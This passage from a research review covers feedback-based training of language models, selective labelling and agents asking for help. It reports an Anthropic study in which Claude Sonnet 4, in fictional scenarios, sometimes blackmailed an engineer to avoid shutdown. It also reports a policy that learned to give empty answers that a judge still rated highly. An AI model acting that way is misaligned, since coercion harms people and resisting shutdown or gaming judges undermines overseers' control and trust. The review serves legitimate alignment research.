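| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
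| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Binary Matrix is an exception to the pattern for multi-turn training, which raised first-attempt success there from 12.5% to 95.0%. On the other puzzles, the gains from both new methods were very large, but in mathematics they were small. The researchers think this is because the puzzle tests closely resembled the training problems. In story writing, self-distillation raised the average score, graded by a language model, from 6.83 to 8.80 out of ten.

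The researchers also replaced each critique with a sentence telling the model only whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked much less well, which is good evidence that the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. But the judge had almost 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so its critiques may have passed on some of its own skill at the puzzles. The result doesn't show how critiques from a judge only as capable as the policy would compare.

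### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) avoids that problem by using the policy as its own teacher instead of a stronger model. Hübotter and colleagues start with a failed attempt. They give the policy the question and the feedback, then recalculate the probability it assigns to each token of that attempt, without generating a new answer. The change in each token's probability becomes the training signal.

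The program that should list the numbers below n but contains `range(1, n + 1)` might get the feedback "Don't include n." The probabilities below are invented, but their pattern matches an example in which Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the same feedback on nearly the same program.

| Possible next token | Probability without the feedback | Probability with the feedback | Signal: ln(with / without) |
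|---|---|---|---|
| "return", at the start of the line | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| "+", after "n" | 80% | 10% | −2.08 |
| ")", after "n" | 20% | 90% | +1.50 |

GRPO would give "return" and "+" the same negative weight. SDPO leaves "return" alone, makes "+" less likely and makes the closing bracket more likely, even though the policy never wrote it.

In words, the loss is the total difference, over all positions in the attempt, between the policy's predictions without the feedback and its predictions with it. In symbols,

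L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ).

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before position t, and π(· | …) is the policy's set of probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another, q: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p / q). At the position after "n", it is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9), or about 1.36. At "return" it is zero.

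Training reduces L by moving the predictions made without feedback towards those made with it. The algorithm holds the predictions with feedback fixed during each update, because otherwise the policy could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric version of the divergence and a teacher that changes more slowly than the policy. When the teacher changed as fast as the policy, training eventually broke down, and accuracy in their coding test peaked at 36.1%, compared with about 49–51% with steadier teachers.

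### How much the error messages contributed

The coding test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the model also received that solution.

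Both methods used the same programming problems, but text feedback explains only part of the 7.6-point gap. In slightly shorter runs, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the policy's own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's pass-or-fail scores. They helped when the policy was also given a correct solution, which anyone can collect by recording which attempts pass.

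SDPO can also run on ratings alone, by treating successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. On science questions and tool-use tasks without error messages, it averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better in biology. Some of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from making better use of ratings.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested a variant that averaged SDPO's signal over each whole attempt, so that every token received the same weight, as in GRPO. It did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the policy seems to have benefited both from better judgements of its attempts and from feedback on which tokens to change.

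The method works only if the model can recognise its mistake once it has the feedback. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin on Qwen3-8B but only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In an older model family, SDPO beat GRPO at 7 billion parameters but did worse at 1.5 billion. Combining the two signals helped the weakest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the strongest. If this trend continues, corrections should be more useful for today's leading models, which are far more capable than Qwen3-8B, but the study didn't test any of them.

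Text feedback has a clearer advantage on problems the model never solves, where GRPO has nothing to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of nine very hard problems, using feedback from its failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, while sampling repeatedly from the original model found one in 41.5%. The test included only problems that at least one of the methods had solved, so these rates would be lower for hard problems in general.

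### When the teacher knows too much

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* appeared in January 2026, and other researchers soon tried the method with different feedback. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared three kinds of feedback for training a model to solve reasoning problems: a pass-or-fail score, a correct reference solution, and a critique that followed the model's own reasoning step by step. Another model, kept fixed during training, wrote the critiques. Step-by-step critiques beat pass-or-fail scores by 16.1 percentage points and reference solutions by 5.3.

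The second comparison is more surprising, since a full solution contains everything needed to answer the question. But the solution may take a different route from the model's attempt, and then it also changes the probabilities of steps that were already good. Kara and Ersoy found that the step-by-step critiques changed the signal mainly at the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. This fits the earlier code experiments with imitation learning from language feedback, where reference solutions also did worse than small repairs.

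Self-distillation has sometimes severely hurt models' performance in mathematics. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B that had only been pretrained fell to a score of zero within 20 steps of SDPO training, while its answers kept getting longer. The paper attributes this to the method suppressing words such as "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models often write before they check a step or change their approach.

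A teacher that has seen the solution answers confidently. The policy learns to copy that confidence, even though it won't have the solution when it is in use. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes how this can become a feedback loop, in which the policy becomes more confident, the teacher is updated to match, and the next round of training makes the policy more confident still. Keeping the teacher fixed reduced the damage. In the coding experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, slowly updating the teacher had worked slightly better than keeping it fixed, so the best choice may depend on the task.

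Hesitation isn't always useful, though. SDPO seems to hurt when it removes checking, but to help when it removes repetition. On one chemistry question from Hübotter and colleagues, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation four times and chose the wrong answer after 5,549 tokens. The model trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens.

The teacher may also reward resemblance to the solution it was given instead of correct reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), which reproduces SDPO's original training and evaluation settings, reviews evidence that such teachers strongly favour the reference solution and can't reliably distinguish the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. One proposed remedy uses corrections to improve ratings instead of replacing them. GRPO's score determines whether an answer was good, and the teacher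 determines only which tokens get most of the credit or blame.

### Feedback written by people

In the main RLTF, SDPO and step-by-step experiments, the critiques came from machine judges, automatic tests or the model's own successful attempts, not from human overseers. These sources can supply feedback on every attempt, and software tests are usually accurate. A person correcting a model's work is slower, gets tired and may disagree with the next person, so the gains may not carry over to human corrections.

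*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques written by people to train a reward model. This is a language model that reads two answers, writes a critique of both and picks the one it judges better. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding it when its choice matches a person's. With only two options, the model can often pick the right answer for a bad reason. For example, one model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly preferred the first, but praised its structure and said both answers were accurate. The human critic had rejected the second because it contained historical errors.

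Even strong models had this problem. When they chose the right answer, their critique was flawed in roughly 20–30% of cases. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the reward:

- a wrong choice earns 0;
- a right choice earns 1;
- a right choice earns a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a person's critique.

A machine judge decides whether the critiques match. In a check on 49 examples, the judge Wang and colleagues chose assessed critiques correctly 86% of the time when it could compare them with a person's, and 49% of the time without one. Because few collections of comparisons include human critiques, they trained another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and had to keep updating it as the reward model changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than using no critiques at all.

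Across seven tests, the reward model chose the right answer 63.4% of the time on average, up from 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The improvement was small but appeared on every test. It seemed to matter more when the researchers used the reward models to train policies. Machine judges preferred the policy trained with the help of critiques 52.3% of the time and the other policy 39.4%.

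This is some of the best evidence that human critiques add something to human comparisons. But writing the critiques took extra time, and the study doesn't show what people would have achieved by spending that time on more comparisons. An earlier paper, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024), leaves a similar gap. Its method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on summarisation with a fifth of the samples, but that would save human time only if a piece of text feedback took less than five times as long to produce as a rating.

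Ordinary conversations with chatbots already contain human corrections, because users often reply to a poor answer by explaining what they wanted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies SDPO to such replies in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model processes its answer again with the user's next message in its context. Training improved its scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without making it worse at other things. The method needs no ratings, but models trained this way would still need to be tested for sycophancy.

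### Good feedback that doesn't help

A correction can teach a model only if the model uses it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under unusually good conditions. A model attempted a problem, and if it was wrong, a second model explained the mistake and the first tried again, up to ten times. The second model had the correct answer, and for some tasks a full solution, but the researchers kept the final answer out of its feedback. The experiment involved no training, so it measured only whether models could use an explanation they had just been given.

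Detailed feedback worked much better than the message "The answer is wrong!" After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than with the bare message. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. The AIME gain amounts to only eight problems, because the set has 30.

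But every model scored lower than it could have if it had used all the feedback it received. On AIME, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 still got some problems wrong at the end. Depending on the task and version, 63% to 100% of these failures occurred because Claude had not acted on clear and accurate feedback. Faulty feedback caused most of the others. People who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 96% of them.

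The cause is unclear. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no more resistant, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained the pattern. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

The models in that study are well over a year old, and later work suggests that training can reduce the problem. Multi-turn training in the RLTF experiments made models better at revising after a critique, even when it didn't improve their first attempts. On the nine very hard programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues tried putting feedback from earlier failures into the prompt without training the model. This method found solutions in 35.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling without feedback and 53.2%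 for training on the feedback. Feedback that a model fails to use in its prompt may still be worth training on. Neither study repeats the *Feedback Friction* test, so they don't show how much resistance remains in current models.

### Does correcting cases change behaviour more widely?

All of these tests measure whether a model improves at the kind of task it received feedback on. Overseers often want the improvement to carry over to other situations too. If they correct a model for deceiving a customer, they hope it will also stop deceiving colleagues and auditors.

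*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to produce this kind of general improvement. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent and could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

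The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI assistant had behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in the new responses, but now it usually explained why. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using about three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

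However, training on scenarios so close to the test mainly fixed misbehaviour in similar cases, and did not reduce it in separate automated audits that covered many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes a known test less useful for detecting a remaining problem.

In a very different set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on these examples improved the model as much on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. Claude drafted each response, compared the draft with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten responses reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting step.

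In that last comparison, the model learned far more from the rewritten responses than from the drafts, which shows how valuable a correction can be. But Claude made the corrections, guided by principles people had written, and the study doesn't compare corrections with ratings. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same scenarios had similar effects to training on written examples, which suggests that the narrow result depended more on the choice of scenarios than on the form of the feedback. Overseers who want a general change in behaviour may gain more from varied cases and stated reasons than from correcting one kind of case in greater detail.

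The effect of a correction also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, another Anthropic study, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. For example, if an overseer tells two models not to forward a customer's email, one might learn to protect people's privacy and the other only to be careful with email.

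## Does choosing what to label beat choosing at random?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of query selection in experiments on simulated robots and video games. They normally sent overseers the pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed most. For comparison, they also trained policies on randomly chosen pairs, which worked better on some tasks. They considered their rule a crude approximation of choosing questions by the value of information. Better selection would also have saved them little money, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

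Random selection is a strong baseline. It takes almost no computation, and it covers each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs, including the kinds that the model is confident about but gets wrong.

### Finding unusual cases

Choosing what to label worked better with pretrained models. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. In the training pool, 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background, so a model could score well there just by looking for water. Only half of the birds in the test set had a matching background.

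In each round, the researchers labelled the photographs on which the model was least confident, then retrained it. The model needed a fifth as many labels to reach the final accuracy achieved with random selection. With equal numbers of labels, it was 11 percentage points more accurate. The selected photographs included far more landbirds on water and waterbirds on land than a random sample would, and only those photographs show whether the label depends on the bird or the background.

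The fivefold saving was the best of four results. Compared with choosing what to label, random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels to identify animals in wildlife photographs, 1.6 times as many to detect people in pictures, and 1.3 times as many to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. The bird test was also unusually favourable to choosing, because mismatched photographs made up 5% of the pool but half of the test. A random sample of 300 photographs would contain about 15 mismatched ones.

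Models without pretraining did no better when the examples to label were selected than when they were chosen at random, and sometimes did worse. A possible reason is that a pretrained model already represents birds and backgrounds as separate features, so it is more likely to be uncertain about photographs in which the two conflict.

### Convincing wrong solutions

OpenAI chose what to label in a much larger project, which it described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked each step of a language model's solutions to mathematics problems as right, wrong or neutral, which is a form of correction. The resulting collection, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

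OpenAI trained a reward model on the step marks and used it to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but the one trained on step marks also did better in smaller tests that used the same solutions for both.

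OpenAI selected about 95% of the data in ten rounds. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) outlines the procedure:

1. A language model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. The current reward model ranks them.
3. People mark the most convincing wrong solutions, meaning those that score highly but reach the wrong answer.

OpenAI then retrained the reward model on all the marks collected so far. A program can check the final answer, so the researchers knew each of these solutions contained a mistake that the reward model had underestimated. This check is a big advantage over rules based on a model's uncertainty, which miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

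The researchers estimated that selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient, but this came from a separate experiment in which their large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring wrong ones and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They trained more small reward models on sets of different sizes, with and without selection, fitted a line to each series of results, and compared the slopes.

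The estimate therefore depends on machine labels and a fitted trend. The largest selected set also fell slightly below its trend line, perhaps because it used up a fifth of the available solutions. When the researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had in the main project, the process became unstable and gave no further benefit.

### Choosing comparisons for a language model

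*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) adapts selective labeling to direct preference optimization. In each round, the model being trained writes new answers, and a rule picks which pairs an overseer or machine judge will compare. Training then uses these comparisons and all earlier ones.

One version of their rule has two stages. It first picks prompts for which the policy's answers have high entropy, meaning that the policy could have answered in many different ways. From those prompts it picks the pairs on which the policy implies the strongest preference. In place of a reward model's score, direct preference optimization uses the change in an answer's probability since the start of training:

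r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the policy before training, and β sets the scale of the reward. Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. A's reward then exceeds B's by β ln 4, or about 0.69 if β is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference gives a 67% chance that an overseer will prefer A.

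Labeling pairs on which the policy already has a firm preference can be useful because the policy learns a lot when the overseer disagrees. If the policy implies a 95% chance that A wins, the training penalty is 3.0 when the overseer picks B, but only 0.05 when the overseer picks A. At 50%, the penalty is 0.69 either way. Choosing these pairs therefore works well if the policy is often confidently wrong, but wastes labels if its firm preferences are usually right.

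Rules that favour uncertainty also tend to pick near-duplicates. The BALD rule measures how much a label would reveal about which of several predictors to trust. Suppose a pool contains 100 pairs of summaries of almost the same news story, and on each pair one predictor gives summary A a 90% chance of winning while another gives it 10%. BALD scores each pair at 0.53 bits of information. The scores for all 100 pairs add up to 53 bits, but the labels together can provide only one bit, because they all help to determine which of the two predictors is right. After the first few labels, the rest add almost no information.

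This would matter less if the developer could retrain after every label. In practice, people label large batches, and the scores stay fixed until each batch is finished.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by adding a second term to the score. The first term favours pairs on which the predictors disagree. The second favours prompts that are far from those already chosen. They measure this distance using the language model's internal representation of each prompt. Once the batch contains a few pairs about one news story, similar pairs score lower.

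On two collections of real human comparisons, this method needed 33% and 68% fewer labels than random selection. The savings were similar with base models from 7 billion to 140 billion parameters. However, Melo and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicted people's choices, and did not train a policy with it.

### Random Is Hard to Beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained on selected examples were little better than policies trained on random ones. It compared random selection with the two-stage rule from Muldrew and colleagues, using the same number of labels for each. The comparison covered four open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained to give harmless answers, give helpful answers, and follow instructions.

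All the labels came from machine judges. Three were reward models: DeBERTa, which is small and fairly weak; Skywork, which is stronger; and Beaver, which specialises in safety. The other three were different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. After training, the judge compared the policy's answers with those of the starting model. Oh and colleagues also ran seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policy had lost other abilities.

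Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six in which a version of GPT-5 was the judge. The table gives five of the 27, chosen to show how much the results varied.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
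| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Selection also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy take about 20 times as long (181 seconds instead of 9), mostly because it has to generate and score more candidates.

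The first row of the table is the researchers' main example of a benefit from choosing what to label. Gemma-2B was fragile when trained for harmlessness, and with random selection its benchmark scores fell by nearly 10 points on average across three runs. The spread suggests that one run lost about 28 points while the others hardly changed. Choosing what to label avoided this collapse. It also avoided a similar failure that occurred with random selection when DeBERTa was the judge.

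But selection did not reliably prevent collapse. On the instruction task with DeBERTa as the judge, the selected data caused large average losses for Llama, while randomly chosen data did not. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen and Gemma each lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

Win rates alone would not have revealed some of these failures. In one harmlessness run, Gemma-2B gradually learned to give empty answers, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled answers were empty. No rule for choosing pairs can make up for this kind of error in the judge. Beaver, which judged the answers, still rated the empty ones better than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

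Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why random selection did so well. First, the policy generates the candidate answers, so even a random pair reflects its current behaviour. Second, a modern pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so this kind of training mainly adjusts its style, and a broad sample is enough for that.

They acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule, two collections of prompts and no model above 7 billion parameters. They did not test rules that seek variety, such as the one from Melo and colleagues, or tasks such as coding and long reasoning. Because no people supplied labels, the study can't show how well selection would work when people disagree or how much of their time it would save.

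### Labelling only what is still in doubt

Other work from 2026 reports gains over random selection. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) start from the idea that a reward model only has to predict which of two answers is preferred. They estimate the difference in reward between the answers, with a margin of error. If the whole range is above or below zero, the preference is settled and needs no more labels.

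Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error, and picks the pair with the largest result. In this invented example, three rules choose three different pairs:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Possible range | Margin minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 to 3.50 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 to 1.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

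A rule that targets the widest margin of error picks A, although the winner there is already clear. A rule that targets the closest contest picks C, although the estimate there is already precise. Zhao and Jun's rule picks B.

They prove that the saving can be large in a simple case. Suppose there are d unrelated preferences to learn, all with a true difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule aimed only at narrowing the margins needs about d/ε² labels, because it keeps labelling every preference until the hardest one is settled. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 15 preferences and ε = 0.1, that is 1,500 labels against 115.

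Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, choosing 50 pairs at a time. They kept a 2-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer on top. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted people's choices more accurately than random selection and four other selection rules. They also used the resulting reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two machine judges favoured their rule over all five alternatives on average, but some of the differences could be due to chance.

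If two answers are almost equally good, a policy loses little by learning the wrong preference between them, so labeling such pairs may not improve it much. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve the policy trained on it.

### How much of CoAct's gain comes from selection?

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines choosing which problems to label with labels that the model makes for itself. The method works on reasoning problems with definite answers. The model answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the provisional winner. The model normally keeps its own label if its answers mostly agree, but if they mostly disagree, the problem is a candidate for an outside label.

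Models can also give the same wrong answer eight times. To catch some of these errors, CoAct picks problems on which the model's attempts agree but which are unlike those the model has already solved correctly. In the final round with Llama 3, 83–87% of the answers CoAct picked this way were wrong.

The outside labels came from GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers. Each method received 300 labels in each of four rounds. The table shows the final accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct).

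| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Best existing selection rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct's outside labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Complete CoAct method | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's selection rule accounts for only a small part of its lead in mathematics. When run without the model's own labels and the new problems the model writes, CoAct scored 1.8 points higher than random selection on GSM8K and no higher on MATH. An existing rule based on entropy and preference certainty beat this reduced version on all three tests. CoAct's rule contributed more in physics, where using the rule alone scored 3.9 points higher than random selection.

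Xu and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, a much stronger starting model. Their results only partly support their conclusion that the choice of method matters less for stronger models. On GSM8K, where Qwen3 started at 88% accuracy, all the methods finished within 1.3 points of one another. On WebInstruct, where it started at 36%, the complete method beat random selection by 9.8 points, a wider gap than for Llama 3. How much room a model has to improve on a task may matter more than its general strength.

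This may help explain why CoAct's results differ from those of *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Competition problems and physics questions require more than a change of style. CoAct also had only 1,200 outside labels for each model and test, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* drew on 10,000 prompts per task. A random sample that large covers most common cases.

### When selection can pay

One reason to choose which examples to label is that important cases can be rare. Suppose 1% of requests to a medical assistant involve a dangerous combination of drugs. A random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99^100), and a developer who wants 20 examples would have to label about 2,000 requests. If a selection rule can raise the share of such cases to 20%, about 100 labels are enough. The benefit would barely show in a test score averaged over all requests, since the dangerous cases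 affect only 1% of the score. The rule also needs some sign that these cases are unusual, and there may be none for failures that no one has seen.

Costly labels are another reason. Suppose random selection needs N labels at a cost of c each. With selection, the developer needs only N/g labels, but each one costs k times as much because the items are harder, plus an amount s for computation. Selection is cheaper if

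(N/g)(kc + s) < Nc, or equivalently s < (g − k)c.

Suppose the chosen items take people 1.5 times as long to label as random ones. If selection is 2.6 times as efficient per label, it saves money as long as the computation for each label costs less than 1.1 times as much as an ordinary label. If selection is only 1.3 times as efficient, it loses money even when the computation is free.

A 2.6-fold gain would have saved Christiano and colleagues about $22 of the $36 they spent. Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each critique and repair of a program. At that rate, 5,000 labels would cost $115,000, and the same gain would save about $71,000 if the selected programs were no harder to repair than randomly chosen ones. Selection should therefore be more useful for corrections than for ratings, although most of the experiments select comparisons.

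The twentyfold running time in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also matters less when people supply the labels. The extra 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 19 cents on a processor that rents for $4 an hour. That isn't worth paying when a small reward model supplies labels for almost nothing, but it is trivial compared with the cost of having a doctor label the data.

Choosing what to label can also help when a pool contains many similar items, provided the rule seeks variety. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool of 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, in which all the hard pairs tested the same narrow preference. A rule that always chose the most closely matched pair did far worse than random selection, because it used most of its labels on the hard pairs and the model learned too little about the easy ones.

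Selection can also help when the developer has outside evidence that a model is wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied this with simulated people, each with a written profile. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted which of two answers each person would prefer, and the researchers could replace 20% of its predictions with the true preference. To choose which ones, they compared the small model's predictions with those of three other models. If the small model gives answer A a probability p and the others give it an average of m, the expected squared error is

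m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

Suppose the small model is 90% sure of A but the others give A only 20%. The expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81, or 0.65. If the small model is at 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the others predict. This rule would therefore label the 90% case first, because the small model is probably making a confident mistake there, whereas an entropy rule would start with the 50% case.

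The table averages results from four groups of simulated people. A score of 100 means that the training labels match everyone's preferences perfectly.

| How the 20% were chosen | All people | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Rule from Muldrew and colleagues | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Entropy | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| Rule from Melo and colleagues | 86.7 | 83.2 |
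| Expected error | 90.1 | 87.4 |

The rule from Muldrew and colleagues did worse than random selection here too, probably because it chose pairs on which the model was confident and usually right. Choosing by entropy beat random selection on average, but only barely for the people whose preferences the model predicted worst.

Policies trained with the expected-error rule also did better, but the advantage was smaller. In a version that gave extra weight to badly served people and a designated group, these policies predicted preferences 0.3 to 0.5 points better on average than policies trained with the rule from Melo and colleagues. The expected-error rule benefits from three additional models. A developer who has those models could use their predictions directly as labels, which might leave fewer errors for people to fix.

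### What simulated overseers leave out

Nearly all these experiments take labels from a machine judge or an existing labeled dataset, because running every method with its own human overseers would be very expensive. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) explains how this can make selection look better or worse than it is.

Items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so a method that halves the number of labels may save much less than half of the work. Simulations miss this because they treat every label as taking the same time. People also disagree more when two answers are close in quality, which makes each label less informative. A label that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits of information about which answer is better, while one that is right 60% of the time gives only 0.03. Simulating the labels with a machine judge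 that gives the same verdict every time hides this difference, and so makes rules that seek out close pairs look better than they are.

Other features of simulations can make selection look less useful. Published datasets have often been cleaned, which removes odd items and leaves the rest more alike, so a random sample is already a good one. Uncertainty rules also tend to pick any bad items that remain, such as garbled text or wrong labels. A team collecting new data could discard these items, but a simulation usually keeps them. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations understate the value of selection overall.

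As a partial check, Xu and colleagues reran CoAct with GPT-5 judging answers without access to the correct solutions. They got similar results and conclude that strong language models can replace people as labellers. That may hold for mathematics and physics, where answers are right or wrong, but the test offers little evidence about matters of taste or values. Ding and colleagues used labels from simulated people for training but asked real people to judge the finished policies. Thirteen raters ranked answers to 96 prompts, and on average they placed the policy trained with the new rule ahead of the one trained with random selection.

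Simulations also tend to test selected data only on the model that helped to select it. Margatina and Aletras describe earlier experiments in which a different type of model learned more from random data than from data chosen for the original model. This may not matter to a developer who collects new feedback for each new policy, but it is a problem for a dataset such as PRM800K, which OpenAI released for others to use.

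## Do models recognise when they need help?

A model partway through a job can't examine everything in advance, as a developer selecting examples for labelling can, and nobody tells it when information is missing. In 2024 experiments by Zhang, Knox and Choi, a small model deciding whether to ask a clarifying question did hardly better than chance. Models now work as agents on long jobs in codebases and databases, where a wrong guess can spoil hours of work.

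### Tasks with something missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this skill at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They took 150 tasks that involve changing large, real codebases and 150 in which an agent turns a plain-English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Annotators then put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all.

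| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query covers "countries in the Middle East", a list that people draw up differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | A request about schools in northern California names schools in the south |

The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced programmer could fill from habit, such as a limit of three retries. They also kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without help and that at least one model usually solved when it had all the information.

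An agent usually has to start work before it can find the gaps. The pit-stop question looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. When the researchers gave it only the task description, it found 11%.

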